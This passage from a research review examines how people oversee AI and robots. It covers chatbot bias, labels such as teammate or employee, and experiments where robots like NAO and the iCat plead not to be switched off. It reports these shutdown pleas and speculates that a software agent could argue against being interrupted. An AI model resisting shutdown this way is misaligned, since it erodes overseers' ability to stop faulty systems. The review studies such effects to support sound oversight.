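For true headlines, people changed their judgments about as much after a wrong verdict as after a right one. They resisted wrong verdicts somewhat more when the headline was false. Perceived political distance from the chatbot made little difference. In the first experiment, a politically distant chatbot raised trust less when it confirmed a true headline that was also distant from the reader's politics, but the researchers found no such pattern for false headlines. They didn't test whether political distance changed how people responded specifically to wrong verdicts.

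Politics had a clearer effect on which chatbot people used. When participants in the second experiment could choose, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one, which was slightly less accurate. So someone who gives every chatbot's answers the same weight can still make more mistakes by choosing a less accurate one that shares their politics.

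In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model that was not labelled as such, then formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics or divided a budget among four areas of government. The biased models influenced their decisions whether or not the bias matched their own politics. By contrast, *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* reports that, in three experiments with 513 people, those who saw an AI as politically aligned with them accepted it and relied on it more. Some of them may have seen it as aligned because they already liked its answers, so acceptance may also have caused the perceived match.

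Race and gender have received less attention in research on advice. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, 215 people completed a live job interview with an AI avatar, and all then received the same scripted rejection. People whose avatar appeared to be a different race perceived more ethnic bias in the process. Those who shared only race or only gender with the avatar thought the process was less fair than those who shared both or neither, a pattern that simple ingroup favouritism doesn't predict. Trust after the interview was high in every group. The participants were applicants, not overseers, and had no advice to accept or reject. Still, employers might learn about a faulty hiring system partly from applicants' complaints, and these results suggest that an avatar's face could affect who complains even when the decisions are identical.

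### Does group membership change the level of reliance or its calibration?

Group membership can change how much people rely on a machine, but a label alone often doesn't. Trust increased most clearly in games where people depend on a machine's goodwill, and a chatbot became less persuasive most clearly after an explicit warning that it favoured the other side. Neither Psyc Bot's university nor ZhengheAI's nationality measurably changed whose advice people took. If a company calls ALEX-3 a teammate, this may therefore affect reliance mainly when employees take the word as information about how reliable or well-meaning the system is.

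None of these experiments shows that group membership changes calibration. Steain and colleagues came closest by varying both group and accuracy, but the way they paired the robots allows a simpler explanation of the result. Because He and colleagues recorded both wrong verdicts and political distance, they could test directly whether people accept more errors from a chatbot whose politics are close to their own.

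A change in the overall level of deference would by itself still affect oversight. Suppose a teammate label makes a manager 10 percentage points more likely to defer to ALEX-3 when they disagree. If ALEX-3 is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, the manager will accept about nine more correct answers and one more error. If it is right in only 40, the manager will accept about four more correct answers and six more errors. The label could therefore improve a budget on routine lines and damage it on unusual ones, where ALEX-3 is wrong more often.

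## Experiments on overruling or switching off a machine teammate

A manager can reject one of ALEX-3's figures and still have it draft the next budget. Switching the system off is a bigger step, and loyalty to a teammate could delay it even after the manager has noticed a fault. Researchers have studied such decisions mostly by telling people to switch off a small robot, but few of these experiments varied group membership.

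### When a human and a robot give opposite orders

Earlier research suggested that people follow a robot's instructions until a human experimenter contradicts them, and then obey the human. In *He said, she said, it said*, Sembroski, Fraune and Šabanović (2017) asked whether people do this because the experimenter has more authority or because they see the experimenter as part of their ingroup. The experimenter had high or low authority, and the robot was either in the participant's group or neutral. The robot and the experimenter then gave conflicting orders, some about small matters, such as moving to another chair, and others about important ones, such as how to diagnose patients in a simulated medical task.

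Neither the experimenter's authority nor the robot's group membership had a consistent effect by itself on most of what participants did. But when the experimenter told them at the end to turn the robot off, participants followed the robot's instructions and left it on if the experimenter had low authority and the robot belonged to their group.

This could mean that loyalty to a machine matters mainly when the human giving the order has little standing. A junior analyst who asked a manager to shut down ALEX-3 might then meet more resistance than the head of finance would. But the finding is a single interaction, which is harder to establish than a simple difference. The abstract doesn't give the sample size or the number of people who refused. Suppose 80 people took part, 20 in each combination, and 8 of the 20 with a low-authority experimenter and an ingroup robot refused, compared with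 2 of 20 in every other combination. Group membership would then raise refusals by 30 percentage points under a low-authority experimenter and have no effect under a high-authority one. The 95% interval for the difference between those two effects would run from about −1 to 61 points, so even a gap this large could be due to chance.

Sembroski and colleagues also looked at several behaviours, and each extra test raised the chance of a false positive. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

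The importance of the request had a clearer effect. Participants typically did what the robot asked in small matters but not in important ones. Since the session was ending, they may have seen leaving the robot on as another small favour. If so, they might behave differently when a shutdown matters.

*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) reports a Hungarian experiment on whether working with a robot makes people more likely to disobey a human's order to turn it off. In the experiment, 106 students did a route-finding task with the humanoid robot NAO, after being told to turn it off at the end. Some students worked as NAO's equal, with each guiding the other along a route. Others supervised while only NAO moved, and the rest described a route to it, with no shared goal. When a student went to turn NAO off, it said it was afraid of the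 dark and asked to stay on.

Thirty-five students left NAO on, and the share did not differ significantly between the three versions of the task (p = .78). With about 35 students in each version, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between any two, such as 33% against 65%, so working together may still have a moderate effect. Among students who had supervised NAO, those who rejected its plea did so faster than students in the other versions, and those who accepted it took longer. Their role was the closest of the three to managing ALEX-3 as a direct report, and their results give no sign that such a relationship makes people keep a system running.

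Leaving NAO on was also only mild defiance. Őrsi and colleagues counted students as leaving it on if they told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. These students turned NAO off after the experimenter assured them that this would not harm it.

### Hesitation over a robot that seems alive

Other experimenters varied the robot's character and kept its relationship to the participant the same. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the code-breaking game Mastermind as partners with the iCat, a 38 cm robot with a movable face. The iCat made either good or bad suggestions, and it either offered them politely or insisted on its turn. Participants were warned in the instructions that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. After eight minutes the experimenter told them to switch it off, and the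 robot pleaded with them not to. Its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

All 38 people whose results the researchers analysed switched it off. The table shows how many seconds they took on average.

| | Agreeable robot | Disagreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 | 15.3 |
| Bad suggestions | 17.7 | 11.8 |

Intelligence and agreeableness both had statistically significant effects. However, the longest average comes from only eight people, whose times varied so much that the 95% interval for that average runs from about 15 to 54 seconds. The researchers warned readers to treat the results with great care.

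Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people saw the intelligent robot as more alive. But the researchers mainly used hesitation to measure this and did not separately ask participants how alive the robot seemed, so the delay can't also confirm the explanation. Participants may instead have felt grateful for good advice. Group feeling is a less likely explanation because everyone was on the same side as the robot. Ratings of partnership were somewhat higher for the agreeable robots, but the difference was not significant.

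*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) independently varied a robot's social skill and whether it objected to being switched off. The 85 participants each spent about ten minutes with the robot NAO, planning a week's activities and answering questions about their preferences. For some, NAO told jokes and talked about itself, and for others it kept to the task. The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that participants could switch NAO off if they liked. NAO either stayed silent or begged them not to, saying it was scared.

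When the robot NAO objected to being switched off, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it didn't object. Its conversational style made no significant difference to this choice, though people liked the sociable version better. Their reasons for leaving it on included respecting its wishes, feeling sorry for it, having been given a choice, and being afraid of doing something wrong. None of these reasons requires seeing the robot as a teammate, since people can also feel sorry for a stranger.

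Among people who switched off an objecting robot, those who had met the machinelike version took 14.4 seconds to do so, and those who had met the sociable version took 6.2 seconds. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hesitation measured attachment. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with people's impression of the robot as a task-focused machine. A long pause can therefore be a sign of confusion, which also makes the iCat results harder to interpret.

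Beliefs about minds may also affect whether people switch off a machine. Őrsi and colleagues describe an experiment by Spatola in which people who believed that mind and body are separate were more likely to turn off a protesting robot. They may find it harder to believe that a machine could have a mind, whichever team it is on.

People may also feel reluctant and act anyway. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, all but three participants agreed to hit a robot when asked, despite reporting negative feelings about doing so. They cited the experimenter's authority as one of their reasons. A survey of how attached people feel to a system would therefore not reliably predict whether they would stop it when told to.

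### An order from one robot to switch off another

In most of these experiments the robot was working properly, so there was no safety reason to stop it. *I Know That Other Robot, You Can Turn Them Off* (Wright, Dang and Sebo, 2025) used a robot that was visibly failing. Fifty visitors to a research centre in Chicago worked with two small robots to build towers from cardboard blocks. "Kit" fetched the blocks and "Alex" managed the work. A hidden operator had Kit make a series of errors, and Alex told the participant how to deal with them.

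| Kit's error | Alex's instruction | Participants who complied |
|---|---|---|
| Brought a block of the wrong colour | Fetch the correct block yourself | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Got stuck pushing a block into the wall | Pick Kit up and move it back | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Rammed a block into the tower, then drove in circles | Turn Kit off and finish the task yourself | 15 of 50 (30%) |

Half the participants heard that the robots had trained together with the same algorithm, and Alex said the two made a great team. The other half heard that the robots had trained separately and had never worked together. The researchers varied the bond between the robots but didn't assign participants to the robots' group or exclude them from it. The orders to interfere with Kit came from a robot, not a human.

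Across all three instructions, participants complied 25% of the time when the robots were a pair and 43% of the time when they were not (p = .035). Five of 25 participants complied with the instruction to switch Kit off when the robots were a pair, compared with 10 of 25 when they were not. A gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so the evidence for an effect is weak for the shutdown alone and stronger for the three instructions combined.

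The rate for moving Kit was also low partly because the scoring was strict. Seven people took the trapped block without touching Kit, which got the work done but did not count as compliance. Counting them would raise the rate from 16% to 30%, the same as for switching Kit off. Others repositioned the block so that Kit could try again. Eleven of the 25 people who had met the robots as a pair did this, compared with 4 of the 25 who had not.

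Wright and colleagues suggest that participants may have come to feel part of the robots' group, or may have respected the robots' bond without feeling included in it. The researchers asked whether the two robots seemed like a unit, but not whether participants felt that they belonged to it, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

Participants may also have had a practical reason to be patient. When the robots were a pair, Alex said that Kit sometimes needed extra time to calibrate. In the other version, Alex said only that robots sometimes need time to calibrate and that Kit probably did too. People have more reason to wait when an experienced colleague tells them a problem is temporary. This might also help explain why participants rated Kit as more competent when it was part of a pair, although it made the same errors in both versions.

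Liking the manager, Alex, did not make people more obedient. The 25 people who met the robots as strangers followed Alex's instructions more often than the other half did, even though twice as many of them (12) described Alex negatively.

Only 30% switched Kit off, even though it had hit their tower and was driving in circles. Everyone switched off the iCat, and about two-thirds of the Hungarian students switched off NAO. One likely reason is that no human had told participants to stop Kit, and the researchers hadn't said whether participants had to obey a robot. Participants also had little to lose by waiting, because everyone finished their towers.

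A company could have a similar arrangement, in which one AI agent checks another's work and advises a person when to shut it down. If the checking agent calls the faulty one a trusted colleague that only needs more time, the person may wait too long. Designers could test whether people act sooner when the checking agent simply reports the fault.

### When people accept a machine's authority

A machine can also press people to continue after they want to stop. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) tested this with 60 people who searched low-resolution radar images for hostile vehicles. When a participant asked to stop practising, a coach urged them to keep going. The coach was a person, a NAO or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped cleaning robot). It was either in the room or on a video screen.

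People continued at a robot's direction for up to 11 minutes, although they complied more with a human coach. Whether the robot was humanlike or physically present had only weak effects. A further study in a population with a strict chain of command gave similar results. But the radar experiment had only 60 people, ten in each combination, so it could have missed moderate effects. Geiskkovitch, Cormier and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, also did not find an effect of the robot's physical form. About half their participants continued a tedious task at a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop.

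Wright and colleagues describe an experiment by Aroyo and others in which most people obeyed an android's instructions to do things that would harm someone else, such as shredding confidential documents. An overseer might similarly give in to a system that argues that it should finish its work.

People don't always work well under robot supervisors. Researchers at SWPS University in Poland found that people worked more slowly and less effectively under a Pepper robot than under a human. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, explain such mixed findings by legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a leader's power as proper. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 431 people in total. Participants decided how to allocate resources under uncertainty, and the leader controlled the final decision and the bonuses.

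In two of the experiments, the researchers varied whether the leader's competence or a fair procedure justified its role. People complied more with a robot when its power seemed legitimate. In the remaining experiment, people formed their own view, and they saw a robot leader as less legitimate than a human one. This difference statistically accounted for their lower compliance with the robot. Because the researchers measured legitimacy in that experiment but did not vary it, something else about the robot could have lowered both legitimacy and compliance. The other two experiments give better evidence that legitimacy changes behaviour, though they used a simulated task with no physical robot.

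An agent that coordinates other agents may need enough legitimacy for people to act on its warnings, but that legitimacy could also make them slower to overrule it when it is wrong. Cao and colleagues measured how far people followed the leader, and the decisions were uncertain, so the results don't show whether people could tell good orders from bad ones.

Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which the researcher Shane Saunderson found that people took more advice from a robot presented as a peer than from one presented as an authority. Saunderson's explanation is that people did not see the robot's authority as legitimate. Őrsi and colleagues expected a robot of equal rank to have a similar advantage when it pleaded not to be switched off, but did not find one. People may consider a machine's rank when deciding whether to take its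 advice, but not when it says that it is afraid.

### From small robots to software agents

Participants' hesitation to switch off the iCat is weak evidence that a manager would hesitate to stop ALEX-3. Participants believed that switching off the iCat would erase its personality forever, whereas a company can usually pause a software agent and restart it later. Pausing ALEX-3 could still delay the payroll or leave a transaction half-finished, so a manager might keep it running without feeling any loyalty to it.

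How much a delay matters also depends on how fast the system acts. The largest difference in the iCat experiment was about 23 seconds. A delay of that length would hardly matter for a draft budget that nobody will read until morning. But if an overseer had to stop an agent by hand while it was wrongly deleting ten files a second, the same delay would let it delete another 230.

The effect of a plea seems the most likely to carry over to software. It was large when Horstmann and colleagues compared an objecting robot with a silent one, and it depended on words, which a language model can produce without a body. The weak effects of physical presence in the coaching experiment also suggest this, though that experiment included no plea for survival. An agent could also give a more persuasive reason than fear of the dark, such as the harm that interrupting its task would cause. Sometimes that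 reason would be correct, and the overseer would be right to let it finish.

The evidence for an effect of group membership is weaker, and depends mainly on one interaction with a low-authority experimenter and on a bond between two robots that participants may not have felt part of. But a short session with a stranger's robot may produce little loyalty, and reports of soldiers becoming attached to the robots they work with suggest that longer use could produce more. People formally responsible for a system might also behave differently from students and research-centre visitors, who would not have to answer for the consequences.

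Most of these participants were also told or invited to switch the machine off, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would stop a faulty system unprompted. Researchers could run a closer test with a software agent, separately varying whether the agent is on the person's team, whether it objects, and how much work a shutdown would interrupt.

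## Experiments that call an AI a tool, a teammate or an employee

An experiment by Wiles and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on whether what an AI is called affects how well people find its errors. The participants were managers in human resources (HR) and finance who review documents as part of their job. The idea for the experiment came from a conference in October 2025. According to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), two HR executives there said that treating AI agents like real employees increased productivity.

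### Five documents in 20 minutes

The 1,261 managers first answered a survey about themselves and their firms, and checked a short document so that the researchers could measure their reviewing skill. About a week later, 857 returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers told 261 managers that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, 274 that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and 278 that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were the same in all three groups.

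The "AI employee" label had no significant average effect on any main outcome. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.48 in the tool group. The "AI employee" label changed it by −0.003 (95% interval −0.040 to 0.034). This rules out an average fall of more than about 0.04, but not a smaller one.

The results differed for managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts. The table shows these results on 100-point scales, with approximate intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

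| | "AI tool" average, org-chart firms | Change under "AI employee" | 95% interval | Change in other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 44 | −7 | −13 to 0 | +2 |
| Recall (share of errors caught) | 37 | −7 | −13 to −1 | +2 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 70 | −8 | −16 to 0 | −1 |
| Asked for another review at a possible cost | 50 | +22 | +8 to +36 | −3 |
| Responsibility given to themselves | 51 | −9 | −18 to −1 | +1 |
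| Responsibility given to the AI | 19 | +8 | +2 to +15 | +2 |

Managers' recall and precision both fell, although the evidence for the drop in precision is weaker. This fits careless reading better than politeness. If managers had only become reluctant to complain, they would have flagged just the errors they were surest of, so their recall would have fallen but their precision would probably have risen.

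Managers also missed most of the errors whatever the label. Across all firms, those in the tool group caught only 41%, perhaps partly because they had about four minutes per document. Removing the "AI employee" label would not solve this larger problem.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

Probably only about 60 managers from org-chart firms saw each label. Of all 813 managers, 713 submitted a review that the researchers could score, so the F1 comparison includes perhaps 55 managers per label. The 22-point rise in requests for another review amounts to about 14 people choosing differently.

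The paper's graphs show 90% intervals, which make results look more certain than the usual 95% intervals would. For F1, the 90% interval runs from about −12 to −1 points, while the 95% interval almost reaches zero. A stricter test compares the label's effect in org-chart firms with its effect in other firms. The evidence for a difference is strong for escalation (p ≈ 0.004), moderate for F1 (p ≈ 0.03) and weak for the two measures of responsibility (p ≈ 0.06 and 0.07).

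These p-values assume that the researchers had planned to divide the managers this way. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists three characteristics used to balance the groups: the manager's field, how often they review work and how often they use AI. Its public fields don't mention organisation charts or list responsibility as a main outcome. The full analysis plan, which isn't public, may include both.

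The researchers asked about organisation charts in the first survey, before anyone saw a label, and they described ALEX-3 as appearing on the department's chart. This suggests that they didn't simply search for a subgroup with a striking result. Still, the paper reports four ways of dividing the managers. If all four had been equally likely candidates, a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, which the escalation result would meet but the F1 result would not.

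In the survey, managers at firms that list AI agents were more likely than the rest to work for companies with more than 10,000 employees (31% against 17%) and to hold the lowest of the three management ranks (43% against 30%). They were also about twice as likely to report that their leaders present AI as a teammate (51% against 24%). Wiles and colleagues checked whether firm size could explain the result, but report no similar check for rank or for how leaders present AI. Perhaps managers respond to what their leaders say about AI, and the chart only reflects that message.

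Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Managers at org-chart firms were twice as likely as others to say their company discourages AI use (18% versus 9%). Large firms may send mixed messages, or some people may have ticked boxes carelessly. Managers at these firms were also more likely to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% versus 59%), yet those who saw the "AI employee" label caught only about 30% of the errors.

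A replication could publish its analysis plan in advance and recruit several hundred managers only from firms that list AI on their org charts. It would also need to use descriptions that differ only in the label, because the original descriptions differed in other ways too.

### Managers did not treat ALEX-3 like Alex

Including a human employee lets us test whether managers check any subordinate's work less carefully than their own. On average they didn't, since their F1 score was almost the same for Alex's drafts as for the tool's. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that managers were most careful when they thought a human had done the work, but this is true only of org-chart firms, if at all.

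Even there, the paper's graphs probably overstate the difference, showing F1 about 5 points higher for Alex than for the tool and escalation about 14 points lower. To make the estimates more precise, the analysis assumes that working at an org-chart firm makes the same difference under the "AI tool" and "AI employee" labels. But the "AI employee" results were unusual at these firms, and this distorts the comparison between Alex and the tool. In a rough recalculation that keeps the three groups separate, F1 is about 3 points higher for Alex and escalation about 5 points lower. The effects of the "AI employee" label barely change, at about −6 points for F1 and +20 for escalation.

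Wiles and colleagues also report a formal test with the human group as the baseline, and conclude that managers oversee AI employees differently from human ones. This test repeats the comparison that used the tool group as the baseline, so it adds no new evidence. The two results are identical to the last digit because both tests combine the tool and human groups when estimating how org-chart firms differ.

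The description of Alex may also have encouraged checking, because it called Alex "a recent hire" from another company, and managers have good reason to read a newcomer's budget closely. The description of ALEX-3 had no such phrase.

With these reservations, the comparison is evidence against group loyalty as the explanation. If managers had gone easy on a teammate, they should have gone easiest on Alex, who was human and undoubtedly on the team. Their other answers also suggest that they didn't see ALEX-3 as the same kind of colleague. When they divided 100 points of responsibility, they gave their team about 33 points if Alex had written the drafts, 21 if the tool had, and 19 if ALEX-3 had. They seem to have counted Alex as part of the team, though the form also had a separate line for an AI system.

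Managers' willingness to share authority followed a similar pattern. In the tool group, about 42% recommended giving such an assistant at least some power to make decisions. The figure was 23 percentage points higher for the human employee and 6 points higher for the AI employee, and the 6-point difference could easily be chance. The researchers did not ask managers whether ALEX-3 felt like "one of us", which would have been a more direct test.

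### Unclear responsibility as an explanation

Wiles and colleagues propose that the label changes whose work the draft seems to be. Managers who use a tool see the result as their own work and expect to verify it, while managers who supervise an employee see it as the employee's work and blame the employee for mistakes. A firm can discipline or retrain a human employee but can't punish software, so any responsibility that managers shift to an AI employee goes to something that can't be held accountable. The researchers call this gap an "accountability wedge". They expect it mainly where AI employees are an official part of the organisation, because elsewhere the title may sound like empty talk.

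One manager they interviewed works with an agent named Kevin. Krass reports that people there respond to errors by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Wiles said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that managers did not necessarily think the AI's work was good, but felt that "it's already not my job."

The fall in felt responsibility is large enough to change some decisions in the simple model of when to check. If an undetected error costs 100 units and checking costs 4, a manager who feels 51% responsible should check whenever the chance of an error is above 7.8%. For a manager who feels 42% responsible, that threshold rises to 9.5%. If managers had skimmed because they thought ALEX-3 was more competent, the "AI employee" label would probably also have made them more confident in signing off on the documents, but it didn't.

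But another result in the paper weakens this explanation. In firms with up to 1,000 employees, the "AI employee" label shifted about 6 points of responsibility from managers to the AI, while F1 and escalation hardly changed. People can apparently hold an AI more responsible and still check its work just as well. Wiles and colleagues also don't report whether the managers who took less responsibility were the ones who missed more errors.

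Alternatively, managers at org-chart firms may have been following a routine. If their firm already sends AI agents' work to a second reviewer, they may normally give it a quick first look and then request another review. This routine would lead them to catch fewer errors and escalate more, without any change in loyalty or conscience.

Escalating was also often the right choice under the experiment's rules, because managers caught fewer than half the errors on average. At org-chart firms, the share of managers whose decision matched the quality of their own review was about 17 percentage points higher under the "AI employee" label.

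Whether the final document gets worse depends on the second reviewer. If that person catches 41% of the remaining errors, the average for the tool group, the two labels give similar results. With the "AI tool" label, managers catch 37% of the errors and escalate half the time, so the two stages together catch about 50%. With the "AI employee" label, managers catch 30% and escalate 72% of the time, so the two stages catch about 51%. The firm would get about the same quality but pay for 44% more second reviews. If the second reviewer also skims and catches only 20%, the total is lower with the "AI employee" label, at 40% compared with 43%.

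### How the press reported the result

Calling the AI an employee had no average effect on how many errors managers caught. They caught 18% fewer only at org-chart firms, but many readers will have seen that figure without this qualification. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarizes the researchers' Harvard Business Review article, gives the 18% for a study of more than 1,200 managers and mentions neither the limit to org-chart firms nor the lack of an average effect. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) also presents the 18% drop and the 44% rise in escalation as if they applied to all participants. Krass reports that the overall differences were insignificant, and HCAMag notes that the label barely mattered for most managers.

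The March 2026 version of the paper gives the fall as 16%, measured by F1. HCAMag reports the same figure for a July version, retitled *Putting AI on the Org Chart: Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. The 18% may come from recall, which fell 7 points from 37, or about 19%, in the March version. Recall is the better measure of errors found, so 18% isn't necessarily wrong, but it applies to fewer than a quarter of the managers.

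In the magazine article, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also say their randomised experiment found that humanising AI can erode professional identity and trust. The working paper supports this only with correlations from the survey. Managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee were more eager to adopt it and more optimistic, but they also worried more about their jobs and trusted their company's plans for AI less. Managers whose leaders presented it as a tool were similarly willing to adopt it, without the added worry.

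These correlations can't show that the presentation caused the worry. A firm that plans to automate jobs may both call its software an employee and give its staff good reason to feel insecure. In the experiment, about 21% of the tool group worried about job security, and the "AI employee" label changed this by less than 1 percentage point (95% interval about −7 to +5). One short description probably can't create or remove a fear that depends on an employer's real plans, so the experiment doesn't rule out a slower effect from long-term exposure to such labels. The label also didn't increase managers' willingness to adopt AI, which is a common reason for using the label. It did increase the share who were comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee by 11 percentage points, from 58%.

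### Calling an AI a teammate and seeing it as one

Other experiments have tested whether a label changes how people see an AI. In *What’s in a Name?*, Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026) studied mind perception, or how much people credit something with a mind. They measured two parts of it, agency (such as planning and pursuing goals) and conscious experience (such as having feelings).

In a survey of 751 employees who used AI at least weekly, those who saw their AI as a teammate credited it with more of both. The researchers then ran two experiments in which students read about a newcomer joining their team. In the first, with 485 students, the newcomer was either an AI or a person, described as a "teammate" or a "support". Calling the AI a "teammate" raised its rated agency from 4.35 to 4.68 on a seven-point scale, just short of statistical significance. The label made no difference for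 a human newcomer, because people already assume that a human colleague has a mind.

The second experiment, with 505 students, compared the labels "teammate" and "tool" for an AI alone. Students saw more agency and conscious experience in the AI when it was called a teammate, and those who saw more agency in it were more willing to work with it. But the label also had a negative effect that perceived agency didn't explain. The increase in perceived agency raised students' intention to use the AI by 0.13 points, while the remaining effect of the label lowered it by 0.35. The researchers suggest that "teammate" may also make people feel threatened or insecure about their jobs, but they didn't measure this, and the negative effect didn't appear consistently in their other studies.

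If the two effects are real, they can offset each other in the average. An experiment that measured only intention to use the AI might then find little difference between "tool" and "teammate", wrongly suggesting that the words don't matter. However, the researchers assigned the labels but measured perceived agency rather than manipulating it, so their estimates of the two effects depend on assumptions about what else influences both agency and acceptance.

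Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, had less success in changing perceptions. They had about 150 people imagine a working day in recruitment or science with an AI described as either a tool or a teammate. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the tool group placed the AI at 28 on average and the teammate group placed it at 31. That difference could easily be chance, and both groups saw the AI mainly as a tool.

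The researchers then compared people by how they saw the AI, regardless of what they had read. Those who saw it as a teammate felt much more team cohesion, the sense of belonging together (a correlation of 0.80). But the two questionnaires overlap, since someone who agrees that "the AI and I together form a social unit" is also likely to report a good relationship with it. Hoffmann and colleagues had also changed their hypotheses after registering the study, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

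Both papers measured how people feel about an AI and whether they would accept it, but neither included an error-finding task. Greater acceptance could even be a warning sign if people also accept more wrong answers. The papers still help interpret the managers' results because they show that people can read the word "teammate" without coming to see the AI as one. In Nass and colleagues' 1996 experiment, a team name alone also had no effect. At firms that don't list AI agents on their charts, managers may have taken "AI employee" as another name for software.

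### Loafing beside an AI teammate

A teammate label could also lead people to put in less effort because the AI seems to share the task. *The Teammate Trap* tested this, but only its data and analysis scripts appear to be public. According to the description published with the data (Nosratabadi, 2026), each of its two studies had 400 participants. In the first, participants screened companies for venture capital investment with an AI presented as either an analytical tool or a collaborative teammate. The study also examined whether perceived AI agency explained any drop in effort, and whether the effect depended on how subjective the task was.

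The second study used content moderation and varied both the label and how accountable people were for their work (low or high), with accountability as a possible remedy for loafing. The title and description imply that the teammate label increased loafing in both studies, but they give no effect sizes and don't explain how the researchers measured loafing. The measure matters because someone who spends less time on a task may be loafing or may be working efficiently. A count of the AI's errors that people missed would be more informative.

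Other research is less consistent. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks observed 28 people in seven groups who brainstormed with a chatbot. Some left the effort to the AI, but most used it to extend their own ideas, and the researchers concluded that AI doesn't inherently increase loafing. Seven groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* reports that an AI teammate's social presence, the sense that someone is there, influences people's motivation to contribute, partly by making them more committed to the team. Humanlike features alone were not enough to do this. Brainstorming and contributing also differ from checking, since an enthusiastic team member may produce many ideas and still accept a colleague's figures without checking them.

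### Accountability as a remedy

If unclear responsibility causes poor checking, firms could keep the label and make the responsibility clear. Wiles and colleagues recommend that every AI agent have a named human owner who answers for its work. They also recommend minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and escalation rules that stop people from relying on a second review instead of doing their own. Their experiment didn't test any of these measures.

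Wiles and colleagues cite older research on people that gives the advice some support. People who expect others to evaluate their judgement tend to examine information more carefully. Putting someone's name on a form may not create that expectation. Managers in the tool group already assigned themselves 59 of the 100 points of responsibility and still missed most of the errors. An owner would probably need to know that someone will check how well they reviewed. For example, an organisation could plant a few errors in the AI's drafts and tell the owner afterwards how many they found.

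The second study in *The Teammate Trap* is the closest test of whether accountability repairs the damage done by the "teammate" label, because it varied both. Accountability might improve everyone's effort equally, which would be good for oversight but wouldn't show such a repair. That would require a smaller gap between "tool" and "teammate" when accountability is high. With about 100 people in each of the four combinations, the study would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference if the "teammate" label increased loafing by 0.4 standard deviations under low accountability and not at all under high accountability.

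Being seen by a colleague may work as well as being formally responsible. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people who wrote code with a human partner and an AI felt more responsible for how they used the AI, and put less AI-generated code in their final work. The effect was strongest when both partners could see each other's prompts and the AI's replies. One participant didn't want to look bad by relying on AI in front of another person. The effect seemed weaker when the two people hardly talked. However, people can use less of an AI's code without catching more of its mistakes, and those who want to look independent may also reject code that works.

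The effect on responsibility could also be different when people compare an AI with a human colleague instead of a tool. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) tests the idea that people who approve loans with an AI take more of the blame for a bad outcome than people who approve them with a human colleague. The managers' answers lean the same way, although the differences could be due to chance. On average, they gave themselves about 56 points when a human had written the drafts, 58 when ALEX-3 had and 59 when the tool had. Managers might therefore feel slightly more responsible after their firm replaces a human assistant with an AI, even if calling the AI an employee reduces that feeling somewhat.

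## Experiments on checking work that a machine has already checked

A manager who feels no loyalty to ALEX-3 and doesn't think of it as "one of us" can still stop reading its budgets closely. After fifty correct drafts, checking the next one line by line may seem a waste of time. The manager may also relax because another reviewer or program has already checked the figures. A good record and an earlier check both make an error seem less likely, and an earlier check also spreads the blame for one. Researchers have to rule out both explanations before they attribute reduced oversight to a teammate label.

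### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people search less well when a robot has searched first. They had 42 students look for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Twenty-two worked alone. The other 20 received the boards after a robot arm called Panda had marked the defects it found in red, and their task was to find any it had missed.

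The researchers blurred the pictures, and students moved a small window over them with the mouse to bring one part at a time into focus. This let the researchers record how much of each board a student examined and for how long. The researchers had prepared Panda's marks in advance instead of having it inspect the boards. Panda correctly marked all 72 defects in the first 240 pictures, but in the last 80 it marked 19 defects and missed five.

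Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, missing 15%, while students working after Panda found 3.3, missing 34%. Cymek and colleagues had expected the second group to search less of each picture or to search faster, but found no significant difference in either. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture and sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to about 11. They also gave similar ratings of their effort and of how responsible they felt. But the statistical tests of area and time left out the last 80 pictures, so they don't cover the period when Panda was missing defects.

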